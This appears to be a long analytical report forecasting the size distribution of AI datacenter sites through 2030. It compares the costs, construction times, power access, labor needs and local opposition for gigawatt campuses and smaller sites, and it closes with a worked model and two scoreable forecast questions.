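Considering grid power alone, the best size for a site is roughly 50 to 500 MW. Many of the gas plants on Epoch AI's list have capacities in the upper half of that range, and the Camus study suggests that flexible 500 MW sites can connect years earlier than usual. Sites of 20 to 50 MW have more possible locations, but each needs its own connection, and many still count as large customers. They make the most sense where a substation or an existing datacenter has spare power. The grid can support a few 1 GW campuses in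 good locations, but 5 GW or more in one place would usually require major new power lines.

On-site power favors large sites and campuses of up to a few gigawatts because they can spread the cost of a pipeline, permits and spare generators over more chips. A 100 MW site can run on engines too, but it then loses its main advantage, being able to use spare grid capacity without building a power plant. A 10 GW campus generating its own power would avoid the limits on transmission lines, but it would depend on a very large gas supply and hundreds of generators.

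Companies will probably shift towards larger sites as they use up the best grid connections. If new datacenters take most of the 76 GW by about 2029, later ones will need new power plants wherever they are built. Medium sites will then have less of an advantage in getting power, unless utilities build new supply near them or batteries free up much more capacity on the existing grid.

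## Comparing cost, construction time and local consent

A company that can find the power could build 1 GW of capacity as one campus, ten 100 MW sites or forty 25 MW sites. All three options would hold the same chips, and chips are most of the cost, so getting them running sooner matters more than small differences in building costs.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI datacenter at $29 billion per gigawatt of total capacity. This seems to contradict *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, in which Patel and Dean put the chips alone at $30 billion per gigawatt.

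The two estimates measure gigawatts differently. Patel and Dean divide the $3.9 million price of a GB200 rack by the 132 kW the rack itself draws. With cooling and other overheads, each rack needs about 196 kW of site capacity, so the racks cost about $20 billion per gigawatt of site capacity. That leaves $9 billion for the buildings and the power and cooling equipment. Chips are then 69% of the total, within Patel and Dean's own range of 60 to 70%. In Epoch AI's estimate, a 10 GW design cost only $24 billion per gigawatt because the racks were priced lower, at about $2.9 million each. The site cost was also $9 billion per gigawatt.

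Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) give a third estimate in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, published by SemiAnalysis. They added up the costs of a conventional 50 MW hall, excluding chips, and got $14.6 million per MW. If they mean per MW of IT power, that is a little over $10 million per MW of site capacity.

A gigawatt campus is largely a hall like this repeated many times. The developer QTS, for example, now designs around 60 MW blocks. There is little reason to expect the building cost per megawatt to fall much above that size, though there seems to be no published comparison of costs by site size.

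Buying in bulk lowers equipment prices, and the discount depends mostly on how much a company orders across all its sites. QTS keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouses in Kansas full of equipment that it bought before any particular building needed it. A company with forty identical sites could do the same. Small developers are worse off because Vertiv, Schneider and Siemens set minimum order sizes for their factory-built systems and favor bigger projects.

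### Running forty sites instead of one

The claim that many small sites cost more to run is mostly unsupported. Patel and Dean draw a comparison with a venture capitalist who ignores small deals, but they give no numbers. Some simple assumptions give a rough idea of how large the difference could be.

- **Staff.** Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If every site needs at least two guards and two technicians at all times, forty sites need at least 800 people. At $150,000 each, they cost $120 million a year.
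- **Spare parts.** Suppose 1 GW of chips uses 400 of some part in an average week. The number of random failures typically varies by about its square root, so a campus that restocks weekly and wants a margin of twice that needs 400 + 2 × 20 = 440 parts. Each 25 MW site uses ten a week and needs about 17, or 680 in total.
- **Security.** For the same total area, forty square sites have √40, or 6.3, times as much fence as one. Sites that run the company's best model also each hold a copy of its weights, so a thief has forty places to try.

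| | One 1 GW campus | Ten 100 MW sites | Forty 25 MW sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racks at each site | 5,100 | 510 | 130 |
| Minimum staff at all sites | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| Stock of one part | 440 | 530 | 680 |
| Total length of fence | 1 | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |
| Sites needing permits and power contracts | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The $120 million for staff is less than 2% of the $6.6 billion that 1 GW of chips loses in value each year. A campus would also need far more than 20 people, so the real difference is smaller. Even if the extra 240 parts were whole GPUs, at about $54,000 each, they would cost only $13 million.

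Permits and contracts are probably the larger burden, because they take up managers' time and can delay a whole site. A standard design helps only partly. The developer EdgeConneX told Bontigui and colleagues that it can complete 30 to 60% of the permit documents before adapting them to a location.

### What an idle month costs

A 1 GW campus has about $20 billion of chips. Each month they sit idle, they lose about $0.55 billion in value if they are written off over three years, as Patel and Dean assume, or about $0.33 billion with the five-year life that Bontigui and colleagues use.

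These losses occur only if the chips have already arrived. Bontigui and colleagues point out that a site opens only once the building is ready, the power is on and the chips are there. If the power is a year late, finishing the building early doesn't open the site any sooner.

The loss also shrinks if the company can use the chips elsewhere until the campus opens. Suppose a 1 GW campus opens six months after its chips arrive. If all the chips sit idle, the company loses $3.3 billion. If it finds room for 40% of them in sixteen 25 MW sites, the loss falls to $2 billion. Renting space costs about $190,000 a month per MW of IT power, much less than the roughly $830,000 lost by leaving the chips idle.

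However, the temporary sites must cool racks that draw more than 100 kW, which most older datacenters can't do. Landlords also usually want leases of several years, so some of this capacity will stay in use after the campus opens.

By the same figures, opening a site three months sooner saves about $1.7 million per MW, nearly a fifth of the $9 million per MW that buildings and equipment cost. Small sites could therefore cost noticeably more to build and still be the better choice, if they do open sooner.

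### The search for 20 to 30 MW

OpenAI and Anthropic sought deals of 20 to 30 MW in 2026, which fits this logic. Uko's account of 22 September links these deals to delays in the gigawatt projects, but it follows a CNBC report from four days earlier, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

Two facts suggest that these deals are a stopgap. First, the companies have kept signing large deals. ITPro's *Reports* describes a six-year, $45 billion deal for Anthropic to use 460 MW of Vera Rubin chips at a campus in West Virginia from the end of 2027, which is about as much power as eighteen 25 MW deals. Second, OpenAI's search for small deals in the Nordic countries may partly be an attempt to replace halted projects. According to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*, the Stargate group behind OpenAI's largest projects halted planned datacenters in Britain and Norway.

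The best evidence for a lasting change comes from Crusoe, the company that built Stargate Abilene. Forbes' *From Gigawatts To Grab-And-Go* (2026) reports that Crusoe is spending $200 million in a year on factory-built datacenters of about 1 MW each, called Spark. Crusoe's co-founder Cully Cavness calls this mix of very large and very small sites a "barbell strategy". *Going big (and small) in AI infrastructure* (Cavness, 2026) argues that campuses will train models while small units run them close to users.

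But Crusoe hopes to make only 100 Spark units a year, or about 100 MW. Oladimeji (2026) reports that the company has contracts for 4.9 GW of capacity for its cloud business alone. Customers can also stack the units, so sales of small units don't show that sites are getting smaller. Forbes reports JLL's projection that yearly sales of prepackaged datacenters will grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $48 billion in 2030, but that growth wouldn't show that sites are getting smaller either.

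The small deals look mainly like a stopgap, though some of the capacity they add will last. If OpenAI and Anthropic are still signing many such deals after their delayed campuses open, that will be much better evidence of a change in strategy.

### Promised and actual dates

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces several late projects through company statements, permits and satellite images. The table combines these cases with the delays to Oracle's projects for OpenAI that MEED reports.

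| Project | Promised | Actual date or latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nebius, New Jersey: first 25 MW | July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Nebius, New Jersey: first 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| Core Scientific, Denton (Texas) and other sites: 250 MW | End of 2025 | Later than 2025 |
| Cloudburst, Texas: first 50 MW of 1.2 GW | Third quarter of 2026 | After 2026 |
| Several Oracle sites for OpenAI | 2027 | 2028 |
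| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | First half of 2027 | 2029 |

The smallest phases in the table slipped by months and the largest projects by a year or more. This is only weak evidence that small sites stay closer to schedule, because Knuhtsen and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate delays and both 50 MW phases belong to larger campuses. Hardly any public records show both promised and actual dates for sites that were meant to stay medium-sized.

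The causes of the delays also differ. The New Jersey developer, DataOne, had never built an American datacenter. The shell went up quickly, but equipment arrived late and took longer to install than planned. The New Mexico project depends on a new pipeline that would carry enough gas for roughly 2 GW of generation. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. A medium site would probably not have needed its own pipeline.

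Estimates of industry-wide delays vary with what they count. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due in 2026, totaling 16 GW, and expected 30 to 50% of them to open late or never. These projects average about 114 MW, so the problem isn't confined to gigawatt campuses. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports an estimate, based on satellite images, that major projects will miss their dates by more than three months, but the companies dispute this estimate.

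Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such estimates rely on unrealistic announcements. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for the biggest cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones. Both views can be right, because a project can miss its announced date and still open when an experienced forecaster expected. However, SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and its stability doesn't prove that it's accurate.

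Even careful forecasts can be too optimistic. Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW during 2026, but by late in the year only three appear to have done so, even after adding the usual overheads to its figures for IT power.

Some apparent delays are only differences in measurement. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* lists Abilene at 824 MW "now" and 1,154 MW "planned" by 1 November 2026. The second number is 1.4 times the first, which is the usual ratio of total capacity to IT power, so the gap probably comes from comparing those two measures, not from an unfinished building. If the "now" figures are IT power, that also explains why only one campus on the list, New Carlisle, is already above 1 GW.

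Campuses that run late can also lose their customers. Oladimeji reports that Abilene's later phases lost their original tenants because of delays and that Microsoft took over the remaining capacity. The chips still ended up on a large campus. Demand can also fall. Crusoe paused a planned 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at a customer's request.

### How long construction takes

A small site is not much faster to build from scratch than a large campus. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventional 50 MW building takes 12 to 13 months to permit, then 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking until it is ready for chips. Epoch AI finds that campuses can reach 1 GW of total capacity within two years of the first visible construction. No campus had reached 1 GW when Epoch AI published this finding in November 2025, so the dates for reaching 1 GW were projections.

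A campus can be this quick because builders work on many halls at once. It can also open in stages, so its first chips can start running before the last building is finished. The small deals save time mainly because they use existing buildings.

### Halls built in factories

Builders increasingly make parts of a datacenter in factories. A typical module is a room of electrical equipment that arrives wired and tested, so that workers on site only have to set it down and connect it. Bontigui and colleagues compared a 50 MW hall that uses factory-built parts throughout with one built entirely on site:

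| | Built on site | Built in factories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction time | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Cost per MW, without chips | $14.6 million | $13.5 million |
| Hours of mechanical and electrical work on site, per MW | 12,000 | 4,500 |

Saving about eight months matters far more than saving 8% of the cost. If the chips last five years, the time saved is worth about $4 million per MW. These figures are estimates from a model rather than measurements of finished buildings. Some operators and contractors also told Bontigui and colleagues that factory-built units have been unreliable.

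Factory construction doesn't by itself favor a particular site size, because the same sections could go to a 50 MW site or a gigawatt campus. Amazon, for example, makes sections of its data halls in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka and trucks them to wherever it is building. Testing the finished system favors fewer sites, because it takes three to eight months and has to happen at the site where the power supply, generators and batteries are connected.

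Patel and Dean's campus forecast goes further and puts the factory on the site. This makes financial sense only on a large campus. If a factory cost $200 million, as much as Crusoe is investing in Spark, it would add $2 million per MW to a single 100 MW site but only $0.2 million per MW to a 1 GW campus. An on-site factory would also avoid trucking limits. Loads wider than about 16 feet need a bridge review that takes one to three weeks in each state.

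The closest existing example is Compass's campus in Red Oak, Texas, which has a factory for power modules next door. Compass also casts its own concrete panels on site. The campus is planned for up to 360 MW, so this approach can make sense well below a gigawatt. The factory can also supply other sites, so it is less of a commitment to one campus.

### Finding the workers

Patel and Dean put the workforce at Abilene at over 5,000 for 1.2 GW. Bontigui and colleagues say it peaked at over 9,000, or about 7.5 workers per MW. They expect a 50 MW hall to need about 300 workers at the peak of its fit-out, or 6 per MW. The counts may not cover the same trades, but they provide no evidence that a gigawatt campus uses labor more efficiently.

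Splitting the campus into forty sites would therefore take about as many workers in total, perhaps 150 to 190 at each. A town can supply that number much more easily than 9,000. Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract people to Abilene. But a campus can move one crew from hall to hall for years, while workers at scattered sites have to travel or find new jobs.

Spreading construction across more sites doesn't solve a national labor shortage. Bontigui and colleagues expect too few electricians from 2027 on, especially in Texas and Ohio. At Abilene's peak number of workers per gigawatt, building 100 GW at once would take 750,000 workers, compared with the 417,000 that Patel and Dean calculated from a lower ratio. Building components in factories helps more than changing the size of sites, since it removes about 63% of the on-site hours of mechanical and electrical work.

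### Whether small sites avoid opposition

AIAIAI.FYI cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed building an AI datacenter in their area, and a Pew survey from the summer in which 54% said datacenters were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. The reported results don't distinguish between a 25 MW building and a gigawatt campus, so they don't show whether people would accept small sites more readily.

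Opposition delays well-funded projects more often than it stops them. By April 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed pauses on new datacenters, and four Indiana counties, none of which had any datacenters, had adopted them. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Developers who expect to lose a vote often withdraw and apply somewhere else. Some pauses are short. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* describes a township that stopped new proposals for six months while it rewrote its zoning rules.

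Texas matters more because so many companies want to build there. Twin Cities News Talk's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) reports that governor-elect Gina Hinojosa plans to pause new projects until residents have stronger protections. She wants community input, union labor requirements and an end to tax subsidies. The pause would last until the legislature meets in January 2027, the month she takes office, so it would be very brief, and its effect would depend on the laws that follow. The outgoing governor's freeze on state permits is already in force. As reported, neither measure exempts small sites.

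Using many small sites creates more places where a dispute can start, but less capacity is at stake in each one. Suppose a gigawatt campus has a 50% chance of a dispute that blocks it, and each of forty small sites has a 10% chance. On average, disputes would block four small sites or 0.5 campuses, but the company would lose only 10% of its planned capacity with the small sites, compared with 50% with the campus. For the forty sites to have fewer blocking disputes in total, each would need a chance below 1.25%.

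This assumes that the disputes are independent, but a statewide pause would stop every new site in the state at once, and opponents in one town can learn from those in another. Spreading forty sites across several states is therefore safer than building them all in Texas.

Building a smaller site doesn't reduce every complaint from neighbors. A 25 MW site with gas generators can still be noisy, and its developer may have less money for quieter equipment. The effect on electricity bills depends on the local grid. Lorica cites a study in which adding a 500 MW customer lowered other customers' rates by about 6% where the grid had spare capacity and raised them by about 3% where it didn't.

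Among small deals, leases in datacenters that already have permits and power are the least likely to meet opposition. They need little or no new construction, so neighbors have less to object to and fewer chances to object. But such space is limited, and once it runs out, a company that wants another 25 MW will need a new building and the consent of its neighbors.

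## Building a forecast of the size distribution

A forecaster can turn the separate estimates into a share for each size class in six steps:

1. Choose a total for the world's AI power capacity at the forecast date.
2. Divide it among users, because a training run normally belongs to one company.
3. Divide each user's part by workload.
4. Give each workload a minimum site size and a preferred one.
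5. Cut the preferred amounts down to what companies can power and build in time.
6. Convert power into compute.

The example below applies these steps to a total of 100 GW at the end of 2030, so each gigawatt is also one percent of the total. Numbers marked "assumed" are judgements, which readers with better information can replace.

### Choosing the total

Published totals differ widely, partly because they count different things. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, starts from about 30 GW of AI capacity at the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI gets the same figure by adding up the rated power of all AI chips sold through 2025 and multiplying by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel expects companies to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100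 in 2029.

Two other forecasts, by Morgan Stanley and JLL, cover all datacenters, including those that do no AI work. EconoTimes reports them in *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) and *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026).

| Forecaster | What it counts | Starting point | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe 2031 | AI datacenters | 30 GW at the start of 2026 | 370 GW by 2031 |
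| Dylan Patel | AI datacenters | 30 GW at the start of 2026 (Epoch AI's figure) | About 275 GW at the end of 2029 |
| Morgan Stanley | All datacenters, IT power only | 136 GW at the end of 2026 | 316 GW in 2030 |
| JLL | All datacenters | 103 GW | 200 GW by 2030 |

JLL expects AI to make up about half of datacenter workloads in 2030, and half of 200 GW is the 100 GW used in the example. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that AI-focused datacenters will triple their power use by 2030, which gives a similar figure of 90 GW when starting from 30 GW.

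These cautious totals are probably too low. Patel's additions would bring the world total to 110 GW by the end of 2027. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that "AI factories", the newest datacenters designed for AI, more than tripled their capacity in 18 months.

A faster forecast has also been fairly accurate so far. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At a constant growth rate, the total would reach 35 million in September 2026, and Epoch AI's data for that month implies about 32 million. A forecaster should therefore repeat the calculation with a larger total, as in the 300 GW case below.

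### Who will use the capacity, and for what

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI developers, open models, recommendation systems, image generators and other uses.

The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five labs. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running worldwide, and the labs used 38% of them. If chips take two quarters to install, 12 million were running, and the labs used 51% of them.

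Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50% in 2027. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Patel thinks they would have to pay far more to take most of the new capacity in 2028, and that restrictions on releasing their best models could reduce the revenue they need to do so. The example here assumes that the five labs have 60 GW in 2030, with 20 GW each for the two largest and 20 GW shared by the other three.

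Forecasts also differ on what the chips will be used for. S&P Global (2026) expects inference to overtake training and fine-tuning as a source of infrastructure revenue in 2027. By 2030, it expects inference to bring in $532 billion a year and the other two $336 billion. But Patel thinks inference's share of compute at the leading labs has been falling for about three months. He estimates that they now use 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing new models and 40% for inference.

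He argues that Anthropic adds more compute every month while its monthly revenue gain has levelled off, so the new chips must be going to research. But lower prices, stronger competition or a delayed model could produce the same pattern. A shift toward research would also be recent, since Epoch AI found that R&D took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from a higher share in 2024.

S&P Global and Patel could both be right, because S&P Global describes the whole market while Patel describes a few labs. They may also classify rollouts (running models for training) differently. Patel expects rollouts to use most of the compute, and others might count that compute as inference.

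The size of the largest training run matters more for site size than the split between research and inference. Research consists mostly of separate experiments, which, like inference, can run at medium sites. According to Patel, Anthropic pretrained its Mythos model on less than 200 MW for about two months, when it had multiple gigawatts. He says the reinforcement learning used even less at any one site. If he is right, a medium site was large enough to pretrain one of the strongest models of early 2026.

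Mythos's pretraining used 200 MW, about 10% of 2 GW. Patel expects training to take a growing share of compute as AI automates more research and models learn continually, so this example assumes that each lab's largest run uses 20% of the lab's compute. It also assumes that half of the run's compute generates rollouts and the other half goes to the trainer. A lab with 20 GW would then have a 4 GW run with a 2 GW trainer, ten times the power used for Mythos's pretraining.

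### Minimum and preferred sizes

The next table divides the 100 GW into parts. The capacities follow from the assumptions above, and the preferences are also assumed.

| Part | Capacity | Minimum site | Preferred site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trainers of the two largest labs | 4 GW | 2 GW each | Gigawatt campus |
| Trainers of the other three labs | 2 GW | About 0.7 GW each | Gigawatt campus |
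| The labs' rollouts, experiments and inference | 54 GW | From one rack to a medium site | Two thirds on gigawatt campuses |
| Everyone else | 40 GW | One rack | One tenth on gigawatt campuses |

Only 4 GW has to be on gigawatt campuses. Companies would choose to put another 42 GW there: the smaller labs' training (2 GW), two thirds of the labs' flexible work (36 GW), and a tenth of everyone else's flexible work (4 GW).

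The two-thirds figure is the weakest number in the example. It matches SpaceXAI, which had two thirds of its compute at Colossus 2 in June 2026, but Google had no gigawatt campus.

The figure for everyone else is low because most datacenters are small. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* counts 3.2 GW under construction at 283 sites in the Asia-Pacific region, and 2.9 GW at 258 sites in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, an average of about 11 MW per site in both regions. Many of these sites will do no AI work, so these averages are only a rough guide.

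### What companies can power and build in time

Companies won't get all the campuses they want by the end of 2030. The example makes two deductions.

The first is for spare grid capacity. When a smaller site can get power sooner, a lab will often move flexible work there instead of waiting for a campus. In the example, an assumed 10 GW moves this way. That is far less than the 76 GW of spare capacity that Norris and colleagues found in the United States, because their figure ignores transmission limits and other customers will want some of that capacity.

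The second deduction is for late campuses. If companies follow Patel's schedule and add another 100 GW in 2030, about 27% of the capacity standing at the end of that year will have opened during it. A one-year delay to every campus would therefore keep roughly a quarter of campus capacity from opening in time, and a two-year delay about half. The example uses 25% (assumed). The full calculation is:

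gigawatt campuses = (trainers + ⅔ × flexible lab work − spare grid capacity + 10% of everyone else) × (1 − share that is late)

With the example's numbers, this is (6 + 36 − 10 + 4) × 0.75 = 27 GW. The campuses that open go to the trainers first.

The other 73 GW goes to smaller sites. The example assumes that 60% of the labs' remaining work, including the 9 GW displaced by late campuses, goes to large sites and 40% to medium ones. For everyone else, it assumes a third goes to large sites and two thirds to medium or smaller ones. It also assumes that every chip meant for a late campus is installed elsewhere. If only half of them are, the total falls to 95.5 GW and the gigawatt share rises slightly, to 28%.

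The last step converts power to compute. Gigawatt campuses will tend to have newer, more efficient chips, but the difference within Epoch AI's database is small so far. The five sites with the most IT power averaged about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt in late November 2026, compared with about 1,050 for all tracked sites in September. Many of the sites missing from the database are older, so the example assumes that gigawatt campuses have 30% more compute per megawatt than other sites.

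| Size class | Share of power | Share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium and smaller sites | 39% | 36% |
| Large sites | 34% | 32% |
| Gigawatt campuses | 27% | 32% |

If capacity is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within the large class, the compute-weighted median is about 510 MW.

The 27 GW of campuses looks achievable. In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed the five sites with the largest planned IT power, from 1,531 MW at Colossus 2 to 2,263 MW at Fairwater Wisconsin. Including typical overheads, these sites total about 12 GW. Companies would need another 15 GW, or about ten 1.5 GW campuses. Since campuses can reach a gigawatt within two years of the first visible construction, work on the last of these could start as late as 2028.

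### Changing one input at a time

The table changes each input while keeping the others at the example's values. The last column gives the gigawatt campuses' share of power.

| Input | Example | Values tested (assumed) | Gigawatt share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible lab work that labs want on campuses | 67% | 33% to 100% | 13.5% to 40.5% |
| Lab work that moves to spare grid capacity | 10 GW | 30 GW to none | 12% to 34.5% |
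| Campus capacity that opens too late | 25% | 50% to none | 18% to 36% |
| The five labs' share of all capacity | 60% | 40% to 80% | 18% to 36% |
| Largest run's share of a lab's compute | 20% | 10% to 50% | 26.3% to 29.3% |
| Tolerance for distance | Only rollouts can be elsewhere | Trainers can be split, or rollouts must stay too | 25.5% to 28.5% |
| Rollouts' share of the largest run | 50% | 80% to none | 26.1% to 28.5% |

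The labs' preference for campuses affects the result most and is the input with the least evidence behind it. Spare grid capacity comes next, followed by campus delays and the labs' share of the total. The three technical inputs hardly matter. When all three change together, the gigawatt share stays between 25.5% and 33%, whereas changing spare grid capacity and delays together can put it anywhere from 8% to 46%.

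The technical inputs matter so little partly because the example assumes labs want two thirds of their flexible work on campuses anyway, so making the other third inflexible has a limited effect. If labs want only one third there, the same technical changes move the gigawatt share from 10.5% to 25.5%. A forecaster who doubts that labs prefer campuses should therefore give more attention to training methods.

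A larger total also favors campuses. If the total is 300 GW and the percentages stay the same, but the lab work moving to spare grid capacity stays at 10 GW, gigawatt campuses have 96 GW, or 32%, and smaller sites have 204 GW. If about 55 GW of that 204 GW already exists at the end of 2026, companies have to add roughly 150 GW at smaller sites. Patel says America gets about 70% of new capacity, which would be 104 GW, well above its 76 GW of spare grid capacity. If smaller sites could grow only by using spare capacity, and the rest of the world had spare capacity in proportion to its share of new capacity, campuses would need to hold about 45% of the total. New power plants or on-site generators at smaller sites would lower that figure.

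### Comparison with published forecasts of site size

Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to a gigawatt, and to connect sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts when they want more than 10 GW. It makes no clear prediction for clusters between 1 and 10 GW, the range that includes the example's largest runs. Several campuses already under construction will exceed 2 GW with overheads, which is more than the one gigawatt it forecast for single sites.

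The second part fits the 300 GW case well. In that case, each of the two largest labs has 60 GW and does a 12 GW run with a 6 GW trainer. A company could put the trainer on one very large campus, but two or three linked campuses of 2 to 3 GW would be easier to power. The sites count as gigawatt campuses either way, so Epoch AI's forecast affects the size of the largest site much more than the shares of the three classes.

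Two lists of actual projects give an average projected capacity of about 540 MW for sites in the large class. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an IEA count of 93 large AI factories with a projected total of about 50 GW. In September 2026, Globaia's published copy of Epoch AI's data listed 86 sites with a projected 35.7 GW of IT power at the end of 2029, or about 46 GW with overheads. The two lists probably share many sites, so they aren't independent. They also leave out most small sites, and their averages aren't compute-weighted medians. Still, they make it hard to believe Patel and Dean's second forecast, that there will be almost nothing between a user's device and a gigawatt campus.

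### Common errors

- **Counting announcements as capacity.** Europe 2031 lists 13 announced projects of at least 1 GW in six countries, from Brazil to South Korea, with almost 24 GW in total, and warns that projects this big may be less likely to succeed there than in the US or Europe. In Texas alone, customers have requested 474 GW, more than Europe 2031 expects for the whole world's AI in 2031. It is safer to count sites under construction and then allow for delays.
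- **Counting linked sites as one.** Data Center Richness reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google's sites around Columbus have over 1 GW of capacity. They are several campuses, and only about 500 MW is for AI. Counting them as one gigawatt campus would overstate both the size of the sites and the amount of AI compute.
- **Inferring preference from feasibility.** Epoch AI's 23-site design is evidence that companies can train across distant sites, but it doesn't show that they would choose to. The opposite mistake is to conclude that inference needs a gigawatt because companies run it on gigawatt campuses.
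- **Extending the record site's trend to every site.** At Epoch AI's ten-month doubling time, the record for IT power would grow 28-fold in four years. If all 99 tracked sites grew that fast, their 20.4 GW would become about 570 GW, more than any of the forecasts above for the whole world. Even the record may not keep up. The trend reaches about 4.3 GW of IT power in mid-2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI tracks is due to have 2.3 GW by then.

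### Two questions that can be scored

Both questions use Epoch AI's database of AI datacenters, which anyone can download as a spreadsheet. They specify the date of the copy because the estimates change. For example, the estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 MW between early and late November 2026.

**Question 1.** On 31 December 2028, what percentage of the operating IT power in the database will be at sites with at least 1,000 MW of operating IT power?

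- Unit: percent of IT power.
- Data: the copy available on 31 January 2029, with Epoch AI's own division into sites.
- Starting point: 14.5% in late November 2026, from Colossus 2 and New Carlisle.
- First estimate: 25%, with an 80% range of 15 to 40% (a judgement). Four of the five largest planned sites would supply about 22% of the power now projected for that date. The fifth, in New Mexico, will probably open too late. More campuses may pass the threshold, but Epoch AI will also add smaller sites.

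**Question 2.** On 31 December 2030, what will be the compute-weighted median site size in the database?

- Unit: megawatts of operating IT power.
- Data: the copy available on 31 January 2031. Rank the sites from the most IT power to the least, then add up their operating H100-equivalents until the sum reaches half of the total. The answer is the IT power of the site that reaches it.
- Starting point: about 340 MW in June 2026, when Colossus 1 was at the median.
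- First estimate: 600 MW, with an 80% range of 300 to 1,200 MW (a judgement). This is higher than the example's median for the whole world because the database will probably still miss many medium sites.

If Epoch AI stops updating the database before either date, the question should be void, because other rankings define a site differently.
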